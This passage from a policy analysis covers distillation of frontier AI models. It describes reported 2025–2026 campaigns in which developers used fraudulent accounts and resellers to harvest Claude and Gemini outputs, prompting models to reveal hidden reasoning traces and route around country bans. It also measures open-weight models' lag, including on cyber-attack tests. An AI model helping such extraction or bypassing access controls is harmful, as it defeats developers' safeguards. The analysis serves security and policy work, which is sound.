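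A follower that already has a strong base model could catch up much faster. Of Olmo's 56 days, about 47 went into pretraining, midtraining and teaching the model to handle long documents. SFT and everything after it took about nine days, even though the team ran each of those stages several times to find good settings. A developer could build its base model in advance, wait for the project to open a new model to customers, and then copy the new model's skills within weeks. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement, though this is hearsay and Anthropic had frontier-level resources. In a slower case, academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

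The compute limit in Forethought's draft treaty would not stop the copying step either. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass over 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the treaty's threshold of 10²⁷. The limit would restrict how good a base model outsiders could build, and the base model strongly affects what a student can learn. But Epoch AI estimates that all of R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so outsiders could use about 250 times as much before reaching the threshold. Outsiders copying a much stronger project model would probably need larger base models than DeepSeek's students had.

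### The experiment nobody has published

None of these studies trains a frontier-scale model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. The students in the controlled comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and most have far fewer. The contrast between DeepSeek's two experiments with RL alone suggests that small models have more to gain from imitation, so these results may exaggerate the benefit at the frontier. But Busbridge and colleagues found that larger students keep benefiting from a teacher up to higher training budgets. The tests are also mainly short problems with known answers, whereas the skills most worth copying from a new model may be the ones needed for long tasks, such as running a software project.

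Olmo 3 nearly allowed a clean comparison between training with and without reasoning traces. Its training data included the traces only after pretraining, so the team could have trained a second version without them from that point in less than two weeks on the same machines. The team did train smaller models by RL directly from the base model, without SFT, but that base model had already been trained on reasoning traces during midtraining. Companies could run the comparison at a larger scale, but publishing the result would mean admitting that they trained on a competitor's outputs, which the usual terms of service forbid.

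## Reported campaigns to copy American models in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, American companies and government agencies have published a lot about who copies American models and on what scale, but very little about how much the copying improved the copiers' own models, which is what a joint project would most need to know.

### What the companies disclosed

The first prominent accusation concerned R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon afterwards. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting OpenAI's models to reveal reasoning traces that are hidden from customers. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI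 wrote that the practice had continued and become more sophisticated, although it had acted against users who broke its terms. It linked most of the activity to China and some to Russia.

Even if the accusation is true, OpenAI's traces probably explain only a small part of R1's mathematical ability, because DeepSeek came close to R1's AIME score with reinforcement learning alone.

The fullest account, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of harvesting answers from the company's Claude models. Together they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes each campaign to its developer with "high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.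 It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against lists of criteria, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and software tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax accounted for more than three-quarters of the exchanges. It wanted to copy Claude's skill as a coding agent, a model that carries out a programming task in many steps with little supervision.

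Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A well-organised follower can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs almost as soon as it is released, although the follower still has to train on them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from the same month, describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its ability to reason in languages other than English. Google recognised the campaign in real time and reports that it protected the reasoning traces, so the copiers may have got much less than the number of prompts suggests. Google blames companies and researchers around the world but names none of them. It saw no direct attacks on frontier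 models in 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

These figures come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. The companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic also uses its disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But the companies can only count what they detect, so the true volume is probably larger.

### How much training data the campaigns could yield

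An exchange can be a single line or a long program, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of training data. In his response to Anthropic's post, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He left out DeepSeek because he considered its 150,000 exchanges negligible.

DeepSeek's fine-tuning set for R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Another count of the same 800,000 examples gives about 4 billion. The table applies Lambert's assumption to each campaign and compares the result with Epoch AI's figure.

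| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Unnamed group, from Gemini | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | 0.2–0.4 |

If the tokens taken from Claude were divided evenly among the three developers, each would have 8 to 21 times as many as R1's fine-tuning set contained. CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that each share would be larger by orders of magnitude. The actual division was also far from even, and DeepSeek took fewer tokens from Claude than it had used to fine-tune R1.

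The totals depend heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. One step of a coding agent's work may be a short command, and at 1,000 tokens per exchange MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, about twice R1's set. But a developer can also collect from several American companies at once, and Lambert thinks the disclosed numbers cover only a small part of the synthetic data that developers make with American APIs. He compares his estimate with the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which has 20 billion tokens, and thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. One ambitious developer could therefore use 200 billion tokens, which is all of Lambert's low estimate or half of his high one.

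### The American government's response

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration would work with AI companies to identify such campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders. Asia Times quotes Kratsios as writing that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

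The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) the day before. The bill would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had sold them access to fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of officials would decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, and the president could freeze offenders' assets in the United States.

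The bill defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model. The attacker must have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries. Training that the owner permits doesn't count, so whether a customer has committed an attack depends largely on its contract.

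A joint project could use the same approach and set out in its terms what customers may do with the answers. But the bill might not help, because it protects only models with an American owner, and a model that nine governments own together may not qualify.

Congress had still not passed the bill in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of both parties had proposed a milder bill in October, which would have the government's standards institute write guidance on distillation. The same month, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not yet put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. Seven months after the memorandum,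 the measures in force were mostly warnings and advice.

The strongest official claims are in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advise American companies to look for suspicious use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

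The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and give no measurements of what any model gained. Part of their account of DeepSeek can't be right as written. They say the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but the public evidence is too weak to show that distillation is the "critical core".

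In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee also held American firms partly responsible, because they help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

### The Chinese defence

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) describes talks between US and Chinese officials in Chengdu in July 2026. US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection of model outputs might amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. It was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

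Distillation is a standard technique, and CNAS notes that OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models. Reuters found many developers openly describing the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into manufacturing, but in these documents it doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

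The defence doesn't address the complaint about false accounts and broken contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. But a breach of contract isn't necessarily theft, and distillation itself is legal.

A joint project could face the same disagreement with its own customers, who might see nothing wrong with training on answers they had paid for. Forethought's draft treaty doesn't settle whether this is allowed. A company in a country in good standing could distil the project's model into a smaller one without clearly breaking the conditions on compute or aggression.

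### How much the copying matters

An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it instead as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, took a position between the two in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and thinks they benefit from it, but considers it unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. She also said that public information doesn't show how large the benefit is. Hardly anyone in the dispute offers a number for it.

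CNAS infers that these campaigns bring a large benefit because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of work into them. It thinks this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the companies were not benefiting. The effort shows that the companies expect to gain more than they spend, but they may not be spending much. At the early 2025 price that Dennis and colleagues give, 400 billion tokens of answers would cost about $7 million, assuming the questions were no longer than the answers. CNAS says today's large training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the copied data saved a developer just a few per cent of that, it would be worth buying, so companies would probably run such campaigns even for a modest advantage.

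CNAS supports the inference with remarks by Chinese researchers, one of whom said the country's AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". Such remarks are good evidence that copying is common, but not that it accounts for most of the progress. CNAS also points out that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed than America's, which suggests that Chinese developers get this data from American models instead.

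Beren Millidge, the Zyphra researcher, offers a different explanation. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge argues that Chinese developers get this kind of data from American models because it is cheaper, and that China has plenty of experts who could take over if the models became unavailable. If he is right, the weakness of China's data industry has more to do with current prices than with any need for American models.

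Millidge is probably right about the long run. But hiring and organising thousands of experts takes time, and the followers might progress more slowly while they do it. Even a temporary slowdown might be valuable to a joint project that needs its lead for only a year or two.

In August 2026, Lambert argued that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more RL. He thinks copied answers help most when a developer moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which American models are far ahead. A follower could fine-tune its own model on a frontier model's solutions to such problems, but it would still have a lot of work to do, including extensive RL.

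This argument depends on a rival's model having little to contribute once RL begins, which Anthropic's account gives some reason to doubt. According to that account, copiers had Claude generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, and DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Millidge himself considers good RL tasks the real bottleneck. If a frontier model can write and check them, access to it helps relieve that bottleneck.

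Lambert answers that the numbers were very small, that grading by a model is unreliable, and that nobody could afford to grade with a model as expensive as Anthropic's Fable. This is persuasive about grading, where a developer would need the rival's model to judge every attempt, but less so about creating tasks, because a developer can reuse each task for many attempts. CNAS adds that some work, such as converting a whole codebase to another programming language, needs a very capable model to judge success. Copying could therefore remain important as RL grows, but developers would copy different outputs from those that mattered in 2025.

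Lambert and the government disagree about whether Fable contributed to Kimi K3, a Moonshot model. In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Lambert wrote in August that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. A month later, the three agencies stated that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

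The agencies may have seen company logs, while Lambert was reasoning from dates and from how developers usually train models. MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, which shows that collection can start very quickly. Fine-tuning also takes much less time than building a base model, so late use of Fable is plausible. But the agencies don't say how much data Moonshot used or what it gained. Even if Moonshot trained on Fable's answers, they could have improved its model only slightly.

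Comparisons of finished models don't settle the dispute either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Copying could explain this pattern, because coding and science skills may be easier to extract, but so could a decision by developers to focus limited resources on the skills customers pay for.

### Refusing access did not keep the copiers out

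Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The three developers got access anyway, through resellers that run large networks of accounts and also serve many ordinary users. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at the same time. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese online marketplaces had made over 50,000 sales. Refusing to serve a country makes copying harder there, but doesn't prevent it while the public elsewhere can use the same model.

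For a joint project, the relevant question is how much more outsiders would learn with official access than without it. Suppose a developer in a non-member country can collect 100 billion useful tokens a year through resellers, and 130 billion if it can also buy access openly. If the first 100 billion already cover most of the skills the developer wants, the 30 billion added by official access will improve its model very little.

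This reasoning applies only to models the project already sells to the public somewhere. If only vetted staff in member countries could use its newest model, resellers would have nothing to sell, and opening the model to outsiders could cause most of the leakage. Official access could also add a lot of leakage if it were better than what resellers offer, for example if it included reasoning traces or much higher usage limits.

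The same problem affects release delays. If people in member countries could use a new model at once while non-members had to wait a year, resellers would have a strong incentive to supply the non-members in the meantime. The project would annoy its partners and gain little extra security. The delay would slow copying only if it applied to the public everywhere.

Official access could even make copying easier to control. A reseller that loses an account can open another, but a country in good standing that broke its agreement would risk losing its access to the models, its share of the project's profits and its trade in AI products. Its government would therefore have a reason to restrain local developers. However, the project would first have to distinguish copiers from honest heavy users, and Toner warns that many of the measures companies might take against copying would also flag legitimate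 customers.

Developers can also miss campaigns when other companies run the service. CNAS explains that when customers use a model through a cloud company, that company handles the requests, and its privacy promises may prevent the developer from seeing them. Other services pass each request to one of several models and can hide the customer's identity from the developer. Each company then sees only part of a campaign. A joint project that served everyone from one central API would avoid much of this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* allows the project to transfer weights to licensed companies that sell access themselves. This would bring the problem back unless the licences required those companies to share their records.

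Followers can also learn without using an API. Toner's examples include a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and the theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor in spring 2026. Another is a former Google employee convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs. A project that refused all outside access would still face these risks.

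Leakage also does not grow in proportion to the number of countries with access. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills into its own model, other Chinese developers can distil them from that model. If that model is open-weight, developers in any country can do the same. Giving a fiftieth country access would therefore add little leakage if a strong developer in one of the first 49 was already copying the project's model and publishing the weights of its copy. The project would gain more from an agreement with that developer's government than from refusing the fiftieth country access.

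## Measurements of how far followers trail the leading models

Developers outside the leading American companies can already query American models, with or without permission. How far they trail therefore gives a rough idea of how much of a lead remains when followers can learn from the leading models' answers. Estimates from several groups range from about two months to ten.

Nearly all measurements of the gap between followers and leaders compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. Open-weight models are convenient because anyone can test them, and since mid-2024 most of the best ones have come from Chinese developers. They are an imperfect stand-in for followers because some followers also keep their weights private. Alibaba, for example, sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights.

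### Two questions about one lag

Researchers measure a lag by choosing a test score and counting the time between when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model did. OpenAI's o1-preview set records on several tests when it was released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched those scores on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses this pair to separate two questions that people often confuse.

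The backward-looking lag is the age of the leading model that today's best follower matches. In January 2025 it was 4.3 months. The forward-looking lag is the time followers will take to match today's leading model. For o1-preview it was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until R1 came out. A joint project deciding whether to open a new model to outsiders needs the forward-looking lag, but measurements of the current lag can only give the backward-looking one.

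A lag measured back from the best current follower can differ a lot from one measured forward from a leading model's release. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek-V2 was the first to do so. A backward measurement in early 2024 would have missed most of this delay, because the open-weight models of the time matched only older leaders. Then in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a month old. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that on WeirdML, a test that sets unusual machine-learning tasks, open-weight models had still not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months.

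The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured, because a follower's best model stays the same until its next release and falls another day behind each day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither the model nor the score it had to match had changed. Lags measured on release day therefore make followers look closer than they are on average.

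### Lags in general ability

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). In May 2026 it measured the lag again for the first five months of that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This increase doesn't show that the gap had widened, because it is well within the first estimate's confidence interval and the averaging method had changed.

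The LessWrong study used 17 individual benchmarks instead of an index. It set a threshold at every five percentage points on most of them and measured how long open-weight models took to cross each one after a closed model had. This gave about 110 usable pairs. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

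Raschka measured the gap using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched the score Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests and combines them with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method chooses the values that best explain who solved what, on the assumption that

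P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day before V4 Pro, scored 1,260. With that 460-point difference, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, so an eight-month lag made a large difference on tasks of middling difficulty.

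Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Lags in cyber attack skills

Cyber skills matter for a joint project because they are an obvious candidate for a ban. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.

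The other is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The best-known, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stop making progress because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks cyber skill.

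The overall range of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months the institute had measured for models released between January and September 2025. Other groups have found similar lags. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 analysis in which the best open-weight model on cyber, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as the leading models had six to seven months earlier.

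When a follower catches up, its version is often much cheaper. On narrow cyber tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. A project that wanted to keep a dangerous skill out of general use would have to consider both when a follower first acquires it and when it becomes cheap.

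### One model, six lags

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and enough groups tested it to show how much the choice of test matters. The 2.2-month figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models on another Artificial Analysis index. The last row is based on when a closed model first scored at least as high as V4 Pro, using scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

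| Test | What V4 Pro matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| ECI, comparing scores directly | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

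Much of the difference comes from whether the developer could prepare for the test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs into another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

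Developers can raise a public score without cheating, by training a model on similar tasks or choosing whichever version scores best. Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he presumes Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind, but he also considers their models genuinely strong. Some public tests have also become so easy that their scores are a poor measure of the gap between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

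Private tests may exaggerate the lag in other ways. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results, and still found a lag of eight months. The LessWrong post speculates, plausibly, that the gap in everyday work is larger than even private tests suggest, since the leading companies learn from more business customers.

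The private tests are the better guide for a joint project, because a rival that wants to do AI research or break into networks needs skills that work on unfamiliar problems. V4 Pro's record suggests that followers gain these skills several months after they reach the headline scores.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI measured the gap in points as well as months. Open-weight models were on average 8 points below the leaders, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI later estimated that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take

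8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

and yet the lag it reported was four. Epoch AI also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

This is because Epoch AI treats uncertainty differently in the two figures. For the gap in points, it subtracts one score from the other. For the gap in months, it allows for noise by randomly resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the scores each time. If the follower beats an older leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up, even if its actual score is lower. In the October 2025 analysis, for example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

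The last day of the period, 28 May 2026, shows how much this matters. GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4 points, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.6. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 in November 2025, so on a direct comparison Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind. But if Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and the slightly better GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the redraws, it would count as level with every model released before GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February 2026, and the lag would fall to 3.7 months.

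When Epoch AI required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is still less than seven months, probably because the frontier was moving unusually fast. It rose by almost 9 points between November 2025 and April 2026, so an 8-point gain took less time than the long-run average implies.

Six months is the better estimate of the typical lag. The four-month figure measures the lag behind the most recent leading model that the follower might plausibly have matched. It gives the follower the benefit of every doubt, so noisier tests would make followers look closer. A cautious planner might still prefer the shorter figure, because a project that wrongly believes it has six months could be in more trouble than one that wrongly believes it has four.

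Different indexes also give different lags, even before allowing for statistical error. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July 2026. On the ECI, K3 came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, the first closed model to reach K3's score of 157.3.

### No steady trend

It is unclear whether followers are getting closer. The LessWrong study found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. On the Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. The two models came out within weeks of each other, but only R1 could write out long reasoning before answering. Whether the gap seems to grow or shrink depends largely on which of the two models begins the series.

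*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking post by the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through open models' lags on one index and found that it reached zero on that date. The post warned that one benchmark could mislead. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### What happened when Anthropic withheld a model

With a leading model that outsiders can't query, researchers could measure how well followers do without learning from its outputs. Anthropic came close to this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI, found that it was the first model to complete the 32-step cyber test "The Last Ones". It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the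 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts in May. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

The best-documented follower is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of a multi-step attack and completed it once in ten attempts. It did not match even the April version of Mythos Preview. In a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

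The single success still matters, because an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to work. Kimi K3's results therefore give some support to Uren (2026), who had argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models was making it pointless to withhold Mythos. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 could solve some long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. But "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts could well alert defenders and prevent the tenth.

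Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that the company held back the weights while it did safety work. In October, Epoch AI put the model six to seven months behind the leaders on cyber. Counted back from October, that lag gives a date close to the announcement of Mythos Preview, but counted from August it gives January or February. GLM-5.3 might therefore have barely reached the level of Mythos Preview after half a year, but more likely it had not. No official test published by early December appears to show an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on cyber.

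Followers probably caught up sooner in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, less than five months after Fable 5, and by Raschka's figures the model was already ahead of Fable 5. If Fable 5 was at least as capable overall as Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview within seven months. But developers had been able to query Fable 5 since the summer.

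It is tempting to conclude that followers do worse without a teacher, at least on cyber. Three facts weaken this conclusion:

- **Mythos Preview was a large jump.** Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If followers usually trail that trend by six months, they would need about 13 months to match Mythos Preview even if they learned as much from American models as before. Their failure to do so by December is what we should expect either way.
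- **Followers had other teachers.** OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench to Mythos Preview's 80%, and did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles, although it was well behind at building attacks from known flaws.
- **Some rivals didn't need a teacher.** OpenAI must have trained most or all of GPT-5.5 before Mythos Preview was announced. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", according to UK AISI and CAISI.

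Withholding a model gave Anthropic very little time alone at the frontier, because another company with similar resources was already training its own. A joint project would probably protect its lead better through an agreement that stopped such companies from training rival models than by refusing to sell access.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filtering a model's answers affects which skills others can copy from it. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyber attacks, so anyone who trained on Claude's answers would have collected many examples of general coding but very few of cyber attacks. That could explain why Kimi K3 is strong on general tests but weak on cyber tests. The two institutes tested the American models with these filters switched off, which revealed skills that ordinary customers could hardly have copied.

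If this explanation is correct, a project could sell general access and keep particular skills to itself by filtering answers. But GLM-5.2 is evidence against it. CAISI found the model six months behind in general ability and only four months behind on cyber, even though its developer is among the companies American agencies accuse of copying. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber attacks than into the coding skills its customers pay for.

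According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), a shorter interruption began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and ended on 1 July, when Anthropic restored them. That is too short a period to learn anything about followers. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 0.7 ECI points in 19 days, while the 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score is 5 points wide. Copiers could also keep training on answers they had already saved, or switch to another company's model.

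### What else a lag contains

A lag shows when a follower reached the leader's earlier level, but not how. Opinions differ widely on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, and measured lags can't settle the question because copying, published research, independent work and compute all shorten them.

A follower can catch up with a leading model through compute alone. Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because Meta used more compute than the leader, its catching up can be explained without assuming that copying played a large part.

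Other followers have caught up with far less compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and in January 2026 it scored slightly higher on the ECI than Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train, though it labels this estimate speculative. Copied answers may have contributed to the difference, but so may better training methods, many of which developers publish. The ratio would also be large if xAI had trained Grok 4 inefficiently.

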